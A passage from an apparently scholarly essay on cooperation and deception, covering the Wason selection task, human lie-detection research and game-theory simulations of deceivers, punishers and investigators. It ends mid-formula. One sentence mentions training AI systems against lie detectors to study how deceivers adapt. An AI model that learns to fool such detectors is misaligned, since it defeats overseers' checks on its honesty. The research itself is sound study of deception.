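In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala doubted that we can learn much from the laboratory results about how people maintain cooperation elsewhere. He accepted that people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them an easy and anonymous way to do it. But the anthropological record from small societies contains little sign of individuals making large sacrifices to discipline free-riders. People there rely more on gossip, ridicule and exclusion, and when they use force, they tend to agree on it first so that nobody faces the offender alone.

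Catherine Molho and colleagues have since studied this in daily life, asking 257 people in the Netherlands about more than 1,500 occasions when they had seen or suffered bad behaviour. They reported in 2020 that people were more likely to confront offenders if they were the victims or had more power, and more likely to gossip if they had less power. We would expect this if people weigh the danger of retaliation. The finding partly supports Guala, although confronting someone is also a form of punishment and can leave the punisher worse off.

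One explanation for why people pay to punish is that they get their money back through reputation. Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand tested this in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016). A participant saw one player treat another selfishly and could pay to punish the offender. Another person then decided how much money to entrust to that participant. People entrusted more to those who had punished, and the punishers returned more.

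Like the wasps' badges, punishment is a reliable signal if it is worthwhile for trustworthy people but not for others. Jordan and colleagues argue that this is plausible because people who expect to gain from long-term cooperation also have more to gain from discouraging selfishness. When participants could help the victim instead, fewer of them punished, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness.

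This may explain why people punish when they have nothing else to gain, but punishers who want to look trustworthy have little reason to act when nobody is watching. The trust they gain also depends on whether onlookers believe the target is guilty, so they can gain as much by joining in punishing an innocent person as by punishing a real cheat.

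## The Wason selection task: do people have a specialised ability to detect cheaters?

In most of these experiments, the experimenter told participants which people had cheated. Outside the laboratory, people have to find out for themselves, and they can't check everybody. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby have argued since the 1980s that natural selection gave humans a specialised mental mechanism for deciding whom to check. They reason that reciprocal help can't evolve unless helpers can tell who fails to return it. Much of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a four-card puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

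### The puzzle

In one version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check whether the rule holds?

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so you have to turn over the A, which might have an odd number on the back, and the 7, which might have a vowel. The K doesn't matter because the rule is only about vowels, and the 4 doesn't matter because consonants can have even numbers too. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (2021), only five of the first 128 students to try Wason's puzzle got it right. Almost half chose the A and the 4, and a third chose only the A.

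Now suppose the cards describe four people in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking cola, one is 16 and one is 22, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19. You need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. The logic is the same as before, but about three-quarters of people get this version right.

### Unfamiliar and reversed rules

People might do well on the bar version of the task because they remember seeing underage drinkers. Cosmides (1989) tested this in *The logic of social exchange* with rules from invented cultures. In one story, cassava root is a scarce aphrodisiac, only married men have facial tattoos, and the elders reserve the root for married men. Their law is that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In another story, the reason for the same rule is that men with tattoos happen to live where cassava grows. In both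 versions, participants were asked to check whether any of four men had broken the rule.

Cosmides gave 24 Harvard students four puzzles each. When an unfamiliar rule restricted a privilege, 75 per cent chose the right cards. A second group of 24 did about as well when the rule was a private bargain rather than a law. In the first group, only 21 per cent chose correctly when an unfamiliar rule described where people lived and what they ate, and 46 per cent did when a familiar rule described how people travel.

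In these puzzles, the cards that could expose a cheat are also the logically correct ones to turn over. Cosmides separated the two by reversing the law to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". A man who eats the root without a tattoo is still cheating, but he no longer breaks the rule as worded.

| Card | Could it expose a cheat? | Does logic require turning it under the original law? | And under the reversed law? |
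|---|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava root | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has no tattoo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a tattoo | No | No | Yes |
| Doesn't eat cassava root | No | No | Yes |

Two more groups of 24 students tried reversed rules, one with laws and the other with bargains. The cards that could expose a cheat were chosen by 67 per cent of the students given laws and 75 per cent of those given bargains. Only one of the 48 students chose the logically correct pair, so the social setting was not just making people more logical.

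The reversed law is a strange sentence, though. Gigerenzer and Hug (1992) point out in *Domain-specific reasoning* that Cosmides had to drop the word "must" to make it read as English. Students who knew from the story that the root was for married men may have restored the original law in their heads and checked for violations of that instead.

### Two sides of a bargain

Gigerenzer and Hug avoided this problem by keeping the rule the same and changing whose side the participant was on. One of the rules they gave to 93 students in Konstanz was that employees who work at the weekend get a day off during the week. An employer can cheat by refusing the day off to someone who worked, and an employee can cheat by taking it without having worked.

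Seventy-five per cent of the students who took the employee's side checked the person who had worked at the weekend and the person who had got no day off. Only 15 per cent of those on the employer's side chose these cards, while 61 per cent checked the person who hadn't worked and the person who had taken a day off. Bargains about pensions and heating subsidies produced similar reversals.

These students were looking for cheating by the other side, but they may not have needed a specialised mechanism for this. People usually take such an offer to mean that employees get the day off *only* if they work at the weekend. An employer who uses ordinary logic to check that unspoken condition will choose the same cards as one who is looking for cheats.

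### Benefit, intent and opportunity

If people look for cheats rather than broken rules, they should do worse on the task when a broken rule wouldn't reveal a cheat. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, treat only intentional breaches as cheating. An accidental breach may do just as much harm, but it poorly predicts whether the person will cheat in future.

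They first varied whether the rule-breaker would gain anything. In an imaginary tribe, anyone who did a certain activity had to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. When the activity was going out at night, which students enjoy, 80 per cent of participants chose the right cards. The figure fell to 52 per cent for staying at home and 44 per cent for taking out the garbage.

A larger experiment used a rule that only children living in Grover City could attend Grover High, a good school that the city's taxpayers supported. Participants imagined supervising four volunteers who assigned pupils to schools, and had to find any breaches. The story varied three things:

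- whether the volunteers had children of their own who could benefit
- whether they meant to break the rule or might have made innocent mistakes
- whether they could easily cheat, or code numbers hid which documents belonged to which child.

When the volunteers had a possible benefit, the intention to cheat and an easy opportunity, 64 per cent of participants chose the right cards. The average was 46 per cent with any two of these, and about 26 per cent with one or none. The rule and the instruction to look for violations never changed, so how people interpreted the rule can't easily explain these differences. The harm done by a breach can't explain them either, because a child admitted by mistake costs the taxpayers as much as one admitted by fraud.

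### A patient who had trouble spotting cheats

People also do well with safety rules, such as one requiring anyone who works with toxic chemicals to wear a mask. Somebody who forgets the mask isn't cheating anyone, so this looks like evidence for a more general ability. Cosmides and colleagues instead attribute this success to a second specialised mechanism, for managing hazards. They note that people find accidental breaches of safety rules as easily as deliberate ones, which fits their explanation because either can get somebody hurt.

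If a single mechanism handled both kinds of rule, brain damage that impaired reasoning about one should also impair reasoning about the other. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient*, tested this with R.M., who had suffered extensive brain damage in a bicycle accident at age 25. The damage affected areas important for social understanding and disconnected the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, on both sides of his brain.

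| | Safety rules | Social exchange rules |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70% correct | 39% correct |
| Patient R.B. | 85% | 83% |
| Patient B.G. | 100% | 100% |
| 37 people without brain damage | 71% | 70% |

R.B. and B.G. had damage in some of the same areas. The problems R.M. got wrong were not the ones other people found hardest, so he probably didn't fail the exchange problems just because they were more demanding. His family also said he didn't realise when somebody was taking advantage of him.

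Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a patient who could reason about exchange but not about safety would make the case much stronger. R.M. also did poorly on tests of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, while R.B. and B.G. did well on them. Deciding whether somebody might be cheating involves thinking about their intentions, but deciding whether somebody without a mask is in danger does not. R.M. may therefore have lost a general ability to understand other minds rather than a mechanism for detecting cheats.

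### General reasoning about permissions

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general scheme for permissions from everyday experience. In this scheme, anyone who wants to do a certain thing must first meet a condition, so the people to check are those who are doing it and those who haven't met the condition. In one of their experiments, the rule was simply that anybody taking "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". Participants got this right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers.

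Since that rule mentions no benefit, the result is hard to attribute to cheater detection. Cosmides objects that the comparison with the letters-and-numbers puzzle was unfair, because only the permission puzzle included a second explanation of its rule in different words.

The volcanic-rock experiment is a better test because all its rules are permissions with almost the same wording. A general scheme should therefore work equally well for each, but it evidently didn't. In a related experiment, only 32 per cent of participants chose correctly when a shop's rule was about where to file blue inventory forms.

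Cosmides and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results refute every theory based on permissions. Even the rules about staying at home and taking out the garbage produced 52 and 44 per cent correct answers, well above the 5 to 30 per cent they report for rules that describe the world. People may have a general grasp of permissions and also pay extra attention when somebody might be cheating.

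### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that the two kinds of puzzle differ in their logic. Participants have to test whether the rule about vowels is true, whereas the drinking age applies even if people break it, and participants have to find those who do. On Fodor's account, the law requires something of beer drinkers, so anyone enforcing it naturally thinks of people who don't meet that requirement. The claim about vowels doesn't require anything of anybody, so people have less reason to think about the 7.

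This is a serious problem for Cosmides's 1989 comparison between rationing cassava and describing where it grows. It also weakens another of Gigerenzer and Hug's results. They used a rule that hikers who stay overnight in an Alpine cabin must bring firewood. When students imagined being a guard checking on hikers, 89 per cent were correct, compared with only 53 per cent when they imagined being a visitor trying to find out whether the cabin had such a rule. The visitor couldn't be cheated, but was also testing a claim rather than enforcing a law.

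Fodor's objection doesn't explain the Grover High experiment, however, because the school's rule was in force in every version.

### Relevance theory

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, argue that most people interpret the rule as they would any other remark, rather than reasoning about "if". They draw whatever consequences come to mind most easily, stop once the remark seems relevant enough, and then choose the cards that would test those consequences. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, summarise the underlying idea as the greatest mental effect for the least effort.

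Suppose an electrician has just repaired a smoke alarm that failed during a fire, and says, "If there is smoke, the alarm sounds." The listener immediately thinks of smoke without an alarm, because that is what the electrician is ruling out. The rule about vowels brings to mind only vowels and even numbers, so people turn over the A and the 4.

Sperber and colleagues predicted that the right wording and context could produce correct answers on any subject and supported this with four experiments that used only descriptive rules. *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001) then showed that context could lead people to right or wrong answers about the same rule, both when they tested it as a claim and when they enforced it as a law.

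The usual mistake is also less foolish than it looks. Let x be the chance that the A card breaks the rule, and y the chance that the 7 does. Somebody who turns only the A reaches the wrong verdict only if the A obeys the rule and the 7 breaks it. As Sperber and colleagues point out, the verdict is therefore right with probability

1 − (1 − x)y.

This is 75 per cent if both chances are one half, and 91 per cent if both are one in ten. Failing the puzzle is therefore weak evidence that people are bad at testing claims in everyday life.

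Defenders of the specialised mechanism replied that it takes over before general comprehension can determine the answer. In *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) reject this and say that researchers have grossly overestimated what the task can reveal about reasoning.

Cosmides and colleagues later argued that relevance theory fails to predict their school results. Finding that a volunteer had cheated despite the code numbers should be especially relevant, since it would show that the safeguard had failed, yet participants did worse when there were code numbers. But the code numbers might have made volunteers who meant to cheat seem less likely to succeed, which would make a violation harder to imagine. Relevance theory could accommodate that, although it would be more convincing if it had predicted the result.

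### Later tests

People do better on the selection task when the rule is about what someone may or must do. This advantage is well established, and Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird found it again in 2018 when they pooled 228 experiments with the task, but its cause is less certain.

A specialised mechanism might be expected to work quickly and with little help from general intelligence. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013) supports this with evidence that a second task that took up participants' attention made them worse at other versions of the puzzle, but not at social exchange versions. But in 2011 Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues gave 112 people a longer set of puzzles and found that general intelligence predicted performance on social exchange and safety rules even better than on arbitrary ones. These results don't directly contradict each other, since a skill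 can be effortless and still be better developed in more intelligent people, but they leave in doubt whether the mechanism is independent of general intelligence.

Cosmides and colleagues also cite evidence of the ability in children aged three or four and among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, as we would expect if it evolved. However, children everywhere grow up with bargains and rules, so they could also learn it, and Cosmides acknowledged in 1989 that her experiments did not test how the ability develops. There is fairly good evidence that people look harder for broken rules when somebody has a reason to cheat, but much weaker evidence that a separate mechanism for this evolved.

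### Recognising a lie

The selection task leaves out the hardest part of detecting deception, because everything on the cards is true. Suppose an unmarried man paints a tattoo on his face before eating cassava root. His card would read "has a tattoo", and a participant looking for cheats wouldn't turn it over, since a man who has met the condition can't be cheating. The task measures whether people know which facts to check, not whether they can tell when somebody has faked them.

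People are bad at telling when someone is lying. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 reports with more than 24,000 judges. Typically, the judges watched or listened to strangers, some of whom were lying, and had no evidence to check. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. They were more accurate when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them. Police officers and other professionals were no more accurate than anybody else.

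In the earlier example, a sender gained 10 from an undetected lie, gained 4 from being honest, and lost 5 if treated as a liar. If receivers catch 47 per cent of lies, a liar gains 0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 5 = 2.95 on average. But they also disbelieve 39 per cent of honest senders, who gain only 0.61 × 4 − 0.39 × 5 = 0.49 on average, so with this many mistakes lying is much the better choice.

Accuracy is low partly because liars behave much like honest people. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had little or no connection with it. Eye contact, for example, is a poor guide, though many people believe that liars avoid it.

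### Believing by default

According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014), people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that doesn't fit the facts, a warning or a shifty manner. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's data knew they were looking for lies, so people probably catch even fewer lies in ordinary conversation.

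Levine argues that this default is sensible because most people are honest most of the time. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that he published with Kim Serota and Franklin Boster in 2010, about 60 per cent said they had told no lies in the previous 24 hours, while 5 per cent of respondents told nearly half of all the lies. If nine statements in ten are true, someone who believes everything is right 90 per cent of the time. Judges with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found would be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47). However, this calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A person should doubt even a statement that is probably true if believing a lie would be ruinous, just as a jay should flee from an alarm that is probably false.

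Chris Street offers a different explanation for people's tendency to believe others. He argues that they make an informed guess based on how often others lie, rather than believing automatically. On this view, people who know that most speakers in a setting are dishonest should lean towards disbelief. The two theories make similar predictions in everyday life, where most statements are true.

People could have both a default of believing others and a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats, because they may be slow to become suspicious but good at looking for cheats once they are. Participants in the Grover High experiment searched well only when the story gave them reasons for suspicion. Two of those reasons, a possible benefit and an intention to cheat, resemble the prompts in Levine's theory.

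### Checking the facts

People who catch a liar usually rely on evidence rather than the liar's manner. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often days or weeks later, and very few had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. The students could only report lies they had discovered, so the study doesn't show how often these methods fail.

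Experiments suggest that background information helps people detect lies. J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw reported in 2010 that judges who knew relevant facts were right 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for those who didn't. For example, an employer who knows which qualifications a university offers can reject a claim to a degree that doesn't exist, even if the applicant sounds confident.

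Judging a statement by its content can also help when there is nothing to check it against. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues found in 2023 that people distinguished lies from truths better when they judged only how detailed an account was. That advantage might not last if liars knew about the test and invented more detail, though the extra detail would give a suspicious listener more claims to check.

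## Two models in which deceivers adapt to detection and punishment

Liars in lie-detection experiments have little time to adapt to the people judging them, whereas natural selection can act on both liars and their judges for many generations.

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, named after a book that Byrne and Whiten edited in 1988, is the idea that such pressures made primates clever. *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On* (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018) describes it as the view that primates' mental abilities evolved to cope with complex social lives rather than with technical problems such as finding food. The hypothesis covers cooperation as well as competition, though people often think it is only about competition.

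The evidence from brain sizes is disputed. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* maintains that primates in larger groups have larger brains, while Hopper and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that if living in a group means being exploited, the hypothesis doesn't explain why primates live in groups at all. They think deception is more likely a consequence of group living than its cause, and that too much deception would break groups up.

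### When deceivers can invade

McNally and Jackson asked whether cooperation itself makes tactical deception worthwhile, a narrower question that doesn't depend on brain size. In their model, pairs of players repeatedly play the donation game, in which a player who helps loses c and the partner gains b. Each player has one of three fixed strategies, and strategies that earn more become more common.

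Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. They sometimes get this wrong, and help an honest defector in a share s of their interactions. A tactical deceiver never helps either, but pays d to hide it. Conditional cooperators fail to recognise a deceiver as a defector with probability q. When they do recognise one, they treat it like any other defector and still help it a share s of the time. Altogether, a deceiver gets help in a share

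q + (1 − q)s = q + s − qs

of its meetings with conditional cooperators. The table gives the average payoff per round when almost everybody is a conditional cooperator.

| Strategy | Payoff | With b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | b − c | 1 |
| Honest defector | bs | 0.3 |
| Tactical deceiver | b(q + s − qs) − d | 1.26 − d |

Honest defectors do badly here and can't spread. Deceivers can spread if

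b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c, which rearranges to c − d > b(1 − q)(1 − s).

The left side of the second version is how much less a deceiver gives up by concealing its deception than it would by helping, and the right side is the help it loses by being caught. This version is the earlier condition for a lie to benefit the liar, with lost help as the only penalty.

With the values in the table, deceivers who escape notice 80 per cent of the time can invade if deceiving lowers their payoff by less than 0.26. If they escape notice only half the time, their payoff before that reduction is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is already less than the cooperators' 1, so they can't invade even if the reduction is zero. With no reduction, deceivers can invade only if q, their chance of escaping notice, is above about 58 per cent.

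Once deceivers have replaced the conditional cooperators, however, they have nobody left to exploit, and each loses d for no benefit. Honest defectors avoid this loss, so they take over. A lone conditional cooperator can't re-establish cooperation, because it sometimes helps defectors by mistake and gets nothing back. In this version of the model, deceivers appear only briefly, but cooperation doesn't recover after they have gone.

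### Why deception can last

McNally and Jackson then let detection improve as deceivers become more common, reasoning that cooperators would learn to spot them. They used the simplest rule, q = 1 − x, where q is the probability that a deceiver escapes notice and x is the share of deceivers in the population. This probability falls from nearly 1 when deceivers are very rare to nearly 0 when almost everyone is a deceiver.

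A rare deceiver now earns b − d, compared with b − c for everyone else, so deceivers can invade whenever d, the loss from hiding a refusal, is less than c, the loss from helping. But as deceivers spread, cooperators catch more of them. When almost everyone deceives, a lone cooperator loses cs per round and each deceiver loses d, so cooperators can return if cs is less than d.

Neither type then eliminates the other. If b, c and s stay as they were and deceiving reduces a deceiver's payoff by 0.2, the two types have equal payoffs when about 68 per cent of players are conditional cooperators and 32 per cent are deceivers. Each type earns about 0.56 per round, little more than half of what everyone would earn without deceivers. An honest defector would earn only about 0.2, so it can't invade this mixture.

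Deception becomes less common the more it reduces a deceiver's payoff. Deceivers make up half the population when the reduction is 0.1 and about 19 per cent when it is 0.3. When it is below 0.05, deceivers earn more than conditional cooperators in any mixture of the two, so they take over. They then lose to honest defectors, as before, because there are too few conditional cooperators left to exploit.

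The mixture depends on detection improving fast enough. The assumption that cooperators would eventually recognise every deceiver is generous, although some animals do learn from false alarms, as the vervets and magpies did. The deceivers in this model also never get better at hiding. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, used artificial neural networks to model players whose abilities could change. They found that cooperative dilemmas can select for greater intelligence, and that intelligent strategies can select for still more, which produces an arms race.

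Deceivers can also persist when nobody detects them. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, placed players on a grid, where they interacted with four neighbours and tended to copy those with higher payoffs. Conditional cooperators could recognise open defectors with some probability, but they never recognised deceivers, who gave up some of their payoff to pass as cooperators. In some conditions the three types replaced one another in a cycle. Cooperators displaced open defectors, deceivers displaced cooperators, and open defectors displaced deceivers because they gave up no payoff for a disguise.

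Because of this cycle, when cooperators always recognised open defectors, raising the cost of deceit at first made deceivers more common, as their main rivals, the open defectors, lost even more ground. A higher cost reduced deception only after the open defectors had died out. In another set of simulations, with the cost of deceit set at 0.2, better recognition of open defectors eventually stopped helping cooperators because deceivers took the open defectors' place. Catching open defectors may therefore just make room for deceivers.

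### Deception in 24 primate species

If cooperation makes deception worthwhile, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often. McNally and Jackson tested this with a catalogue of deception that Byrne and Whiten had compiled from primatologists' reports.

Whiten and Byrne (1988) note in *Tactical deception in primates* that deception is rare among animals that know each other well, so any one researcher sees only a few cases and hesitates to publish them. They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and included all 75 records they received, even the doubtful ones. In one of their own examples, a baboon being chased suddenly stood alert and stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they see a predator or another group. Its pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

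In 1992, Byrne and Whiten reported in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* that baboons and especially chimpanzees had unusually many records of deception, even allowing for how much researchers had studied them. Lemurs and their close relatives had none. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Byrne and Corp found that species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, had more records. They suggested that neocortex size may limit how well animals learn in social situations.

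McNally and Jackson added more recent reports and gave each of 24 species a cooperation score from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They controlled for neocortex size, how closely the species were related, and the number of scientific papers about each one.

Species with higher cooperation scores had significantly more records of deception. Among free-ranging animals, each extra point raised the logarithm of the number of records plus one by 0.96. If the logarithm is natural, that is roughly 2.6 times as many records per point (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.3 to 5.3). Neocortex size had no significant effect once the analysis included cooperation.

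The underlying data are weak. Nearly all the records of deception are anecdotes, and a species scored a point for a form of cooperation whether it was common or seen only occasionally. Whiten and Byrne wondered whether chimpanzees are special or whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists keen to find cleverness. Such scientists might also be quicker to report alliances and food sharing, which would produce a correlation even if cooperation and deception were unrelated. Adjusting for the number of papers wouldn't remove this bias. Experiments haven't settled the matter either. *In what sense are dogs special?* calls the experimental evidence for deception in chimpanzees weak, although chimpanzees do seem to hide food from rivals.

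The analysis also didn't control for group size. Animals in large groups have more companions to deceive and perhaps more reason to form coalitions, which would fit Dunbar and Shultz's view as well as McNally and Jackson's. McNally and Jackson describe the comparison as initial support for their hypothesis rather than an authoritative test. They also predict more deception where cooperation requires a greater sacrifice. That prediction might provide a better test because researchers could compare different activities within one species.

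### Adding deceivers to a public goods game

McNally and Jackson's cooperators can only refuse to help a deceiver. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) simulates populations in which agents can also give up some of their payoff to investigate and punish. The agents play a public goods game in which the common pot represents shared knowledge. Cooperators contribute true information, defectors contribute nothing, and deceivers pass off false information as a contribution. Deception in this model always conceals free-riding, so the model can't represent someone who contributes fully but lies about something else.

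Each population had 100 agents, and five played at a time. Each contributor put 1 unit into a pot, which was then tripled. Agents could stay out of the game as "loners" and receive 0.3. They tended to copy strategies that earned more, and occasionally switched at random. Every run started with only defectors and lasted 100,000 games. Sarkadi and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times with strong imitation, in which agents always adopted the better strategy, and 1,000 times with weaker imitation, in which they sometimes adopted a worse one.

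There were several kinds of enforcer, all of whom also contributed to the pot. Peer-punishers paid to fine individual defectors. Pool-punishers paid a fixed amount in advance, as if to fund a police force. Neither kind could detect deceivers. Interrogators could detect them but ignored open defectors. Hybrids dealt with both. The table gives the average share of agents, including enforcers, who contributed honestly at the end.

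| Deceivers possible? | Enforcers available | Strong imitation | Weaker imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | 99% | 99% |
| Yes | Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| Yes | Pool-punishers and interrogators | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Yes | Peer-punishers and interrogators | 20.3% | 20.2% |
| Yes | Pool-punishing hybrids | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| Yes | Peer-punishing hybrids | 77% | 27.8% |

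Punishment worked almost perfectly until deceivers appeared. After that, only the peer-punishing hybrids restored cooperation, and only when imitation was strong, a pattern that the payoffs mostly explain.

Any two agents have a 4 in 99 chance of being in the same game. A peer-punisher fines a defector 0.7, so each peer-punisher in the population reduces a defector's average payoff by about 0.028. A defector saves 1 by not contributing, so about 36 peer-punishers are enough to make open defection a bad choice.

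Sarkadi and colleagues prevented second-order free-riding by taxing ordinary cooperators, who contribute but don't punish. The tax works out at about 0.02 per game. Peer-punishers don't pay it, and when there are no defectors to punish, they have no punishment costs either. They then earn slightly more than ordinary cooperators, which is why they made up nearly the whole population in the version without deceivers.

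A deceiver pays neither the contribution nor the fine, but it must make an effort to keep up the pretence, and that effort grows with the number of agents who defect openly. Sarkadi and colleagues based this on Levine's truth-default theory, reasoning that people are easier to fool when they see little cheating. In a population of peer-punishers nobody defects openly, so deceiving takes no effort and a deceiver earns 1 more than everyone else.

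Deceivers should therefore spread until there is little left in the pot. Open defectors then do slightly better than deceivers, because they don't have to pretend, and loners do better than either. Among loners, a few cooperators can profit by playing with one another, and the cycle can begin again. A cycle like this is probably why no strategy made up more than about a third of the population on average once peer-punishers and pool-punishers faced deceivers.

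### Why one agent has to do both jobs

The model multiplies an interrogator's fine for deception, 0.8, by the deceiver's risk of getting caught, which is 0.5 at the default level of skill. Each interrogator therefore reduces a deceiver's average payoff by only about 0.016, so about 62 interrogators are needed to cancel the 1 that a deceiver saves.

If different agents punish and interrogate, the population needs about 36 punishers and 62 interrogators, or 98 of its 100 members. Nothing in the game keeps the numbers in that narrow range. A few extra punishers would leave too few interrogators to keep out deceivers, and a few extra interrogators would leave too few punishers to keep out defectors. Hybrids do both jobs, so 62 of them can deter both kinds of free-rider, which leaves much more room for random changes.

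Combining the jobs didn't help pool-punishers, because they pay 0.7 in every game even when nobody has cheated for a long time. An ordinary cooperator pays only 0.02 in tax, so cooperators soon replace the enforcers and free-riders return. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that societies should regulate shared knowledge through decentralised investigation, in which members check and penalise one another, rather than through a central institution. Their results support this only if central enforcement has high fixed costs. A central institution with lower fixed costs might have done as well as the peer-punishing hybrids, or better.

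### A margin of 0.0002

The success of the peer-punishing hybrids is fragile too. Interrogators can't tell an ordinary cooperator from a deceiver without checking, so hybrids lose 0.5 in payoff for each ordinary cooperator they meet. Peer-punishers avoid this loss because open defectors are easy to recognise.

If one ordinary cooperator appears among 99 hybrids, it loses 0.02 per game to the tax. Each hybrid loses an average of 0.02 by interrogating the cooperator but gets back a tiny share of the tax, so its payoff is about 0.0002 higher than the cooperator's.

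Under strong imitation this is enough, because agents never copy a strategy that earns less, however small the difference. Under weaker imitation it probably isn't. In the standard formula for such models, an agent copies another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−sΔ)),

where Δ is how much more the other agent earns and s now stands for the strength of imitation. Sarkadi and colleagues set s to 1,000 in the weaker condition. With Δ at −0.0002, a hybrid that compares itself with the lone cooperator copies it about 45 per cent of the time. Once there are two ordinary cooperators, each hybrid has to pay for interrogating both, and the cooperators earn about 0.02 more than the hybrids. They then spread quickly, and when too few hybrids remain, free-riders come back.

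Two cooperators will also occasionally appear together by chance under strong imitation, which may be why the hybrids reached 77 per cent cooperation rather than the 99 per cent that peer-punishers reached when there were no deceivers. The result also depends on the tax and the cost of an interrogation both being 0.5. If an interrogation cost 0.6, even a lone cooperator would earn more than the hybrids, and strong imitation would help it spread. A higher tax should have the opposite effect, and Sarkadi and colleagues found that raising it promoted hybrids. Where nobody could detect deception, raising the tax helped deceivers, who don't pay it.

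The main weakness of the hybrids is that they use resources to check honest agents. When everybody behaves well, punishment takes few resources but investigation still takes many, so agents who leave investigation to others can earn more until too few investigators are left.

### Very skilled deceivers

Let k be a deceiver's communicative skill, from 0 to 1. It was 0.5 in the main simulations, and the risk of getting caught is 1 − k. A deceiver surrounded by hybrids has four of them in each game, so it loses 4 × 0.8 × (1 − k) on average and saves 1. Ignoring the hybrids' own small costs, it comes out ahead when

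3.2(1 − k) < 1, that is, when k > 0.69.

Including those costs lowers the threshold to about 0.68. The hybrids' success at a skill of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of how they would do against better liars. Sarkadi and colleagues found that when skill approached its maximum, no other strategy could displace deception, with or without hybrids.

A larger fine can offset some of a deceiver's skill. Deterring a deceiver in a population of hybrids requires 4F(1 − k) to be more than about 1, where F is the fine and k is the deceiver's skill. The fine has to exceed 2.5 at a skill of 0.9 and 25 at a skill of 0.99, and at a skill of 1 no fine is large enough. In the simulations, raising the fine reduced the number of deceivers wherever some agents could impose it, but it increased overall cooperation only when the same agents also punished defectors. Pool-punishing hybrids needed a fine above 800,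 a thousand times the default.

Every deceiver in a given simulation has the same skill, and neither deceivers nor hybrids can improve. If skill could vary, selection would favour more skilled deceivers wherever there were interrogators. Among hybrids, a deceiver with a skill of 0.6 would lose 0.32 less per game than one with 0.5, and a single agent that reached 0.7 could start an invasion. Better interrogators might evolve in response, but their extra ability would probably lower their payoffs, even while deceivers were rare. Experiments that train AI systems against lie detectors are a more direct test of adaptation, because the deceiver's skill can change during training.

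The two models also make nearly opposite assumptions about suspicion. McNally and Jackson's cooperators catch more deceivers as deception spreads. In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, agents become less trusting only when others defect openly, and they count deceivers as trustworthy however many there are. Deceivers in the second model would be less successful if their victims could notice that the pot was nearly empty and infer that some agents had deceived them.

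### Adding truth-tellers or investigators

Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, tested adding agents that never change their strategy, instead of relying on investigators to earn enough to persist. Their simpler game has deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, who are honest and give up some of their payoff to check others. The payoffs are relative, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. In the main simulations, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, a truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator because it doesn't give up payoff to check, and an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, so the population tends to cycle.

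Adding agents that always told the truth increased deception among the rest. Adding agents that always investigated reduced it and made truth-telling more common. The arithmetic is simple if everybody interacts with everybody else. Let z be the share of permanent truth-tellers and y the share of investigators, with deceivers making up the rest. A deceiver earns 0.1z − 0.15y, while an investigator earns 0.15(1 − z − y) − 0.25z. The deceiver's advantage is

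0.5z − 0.15,

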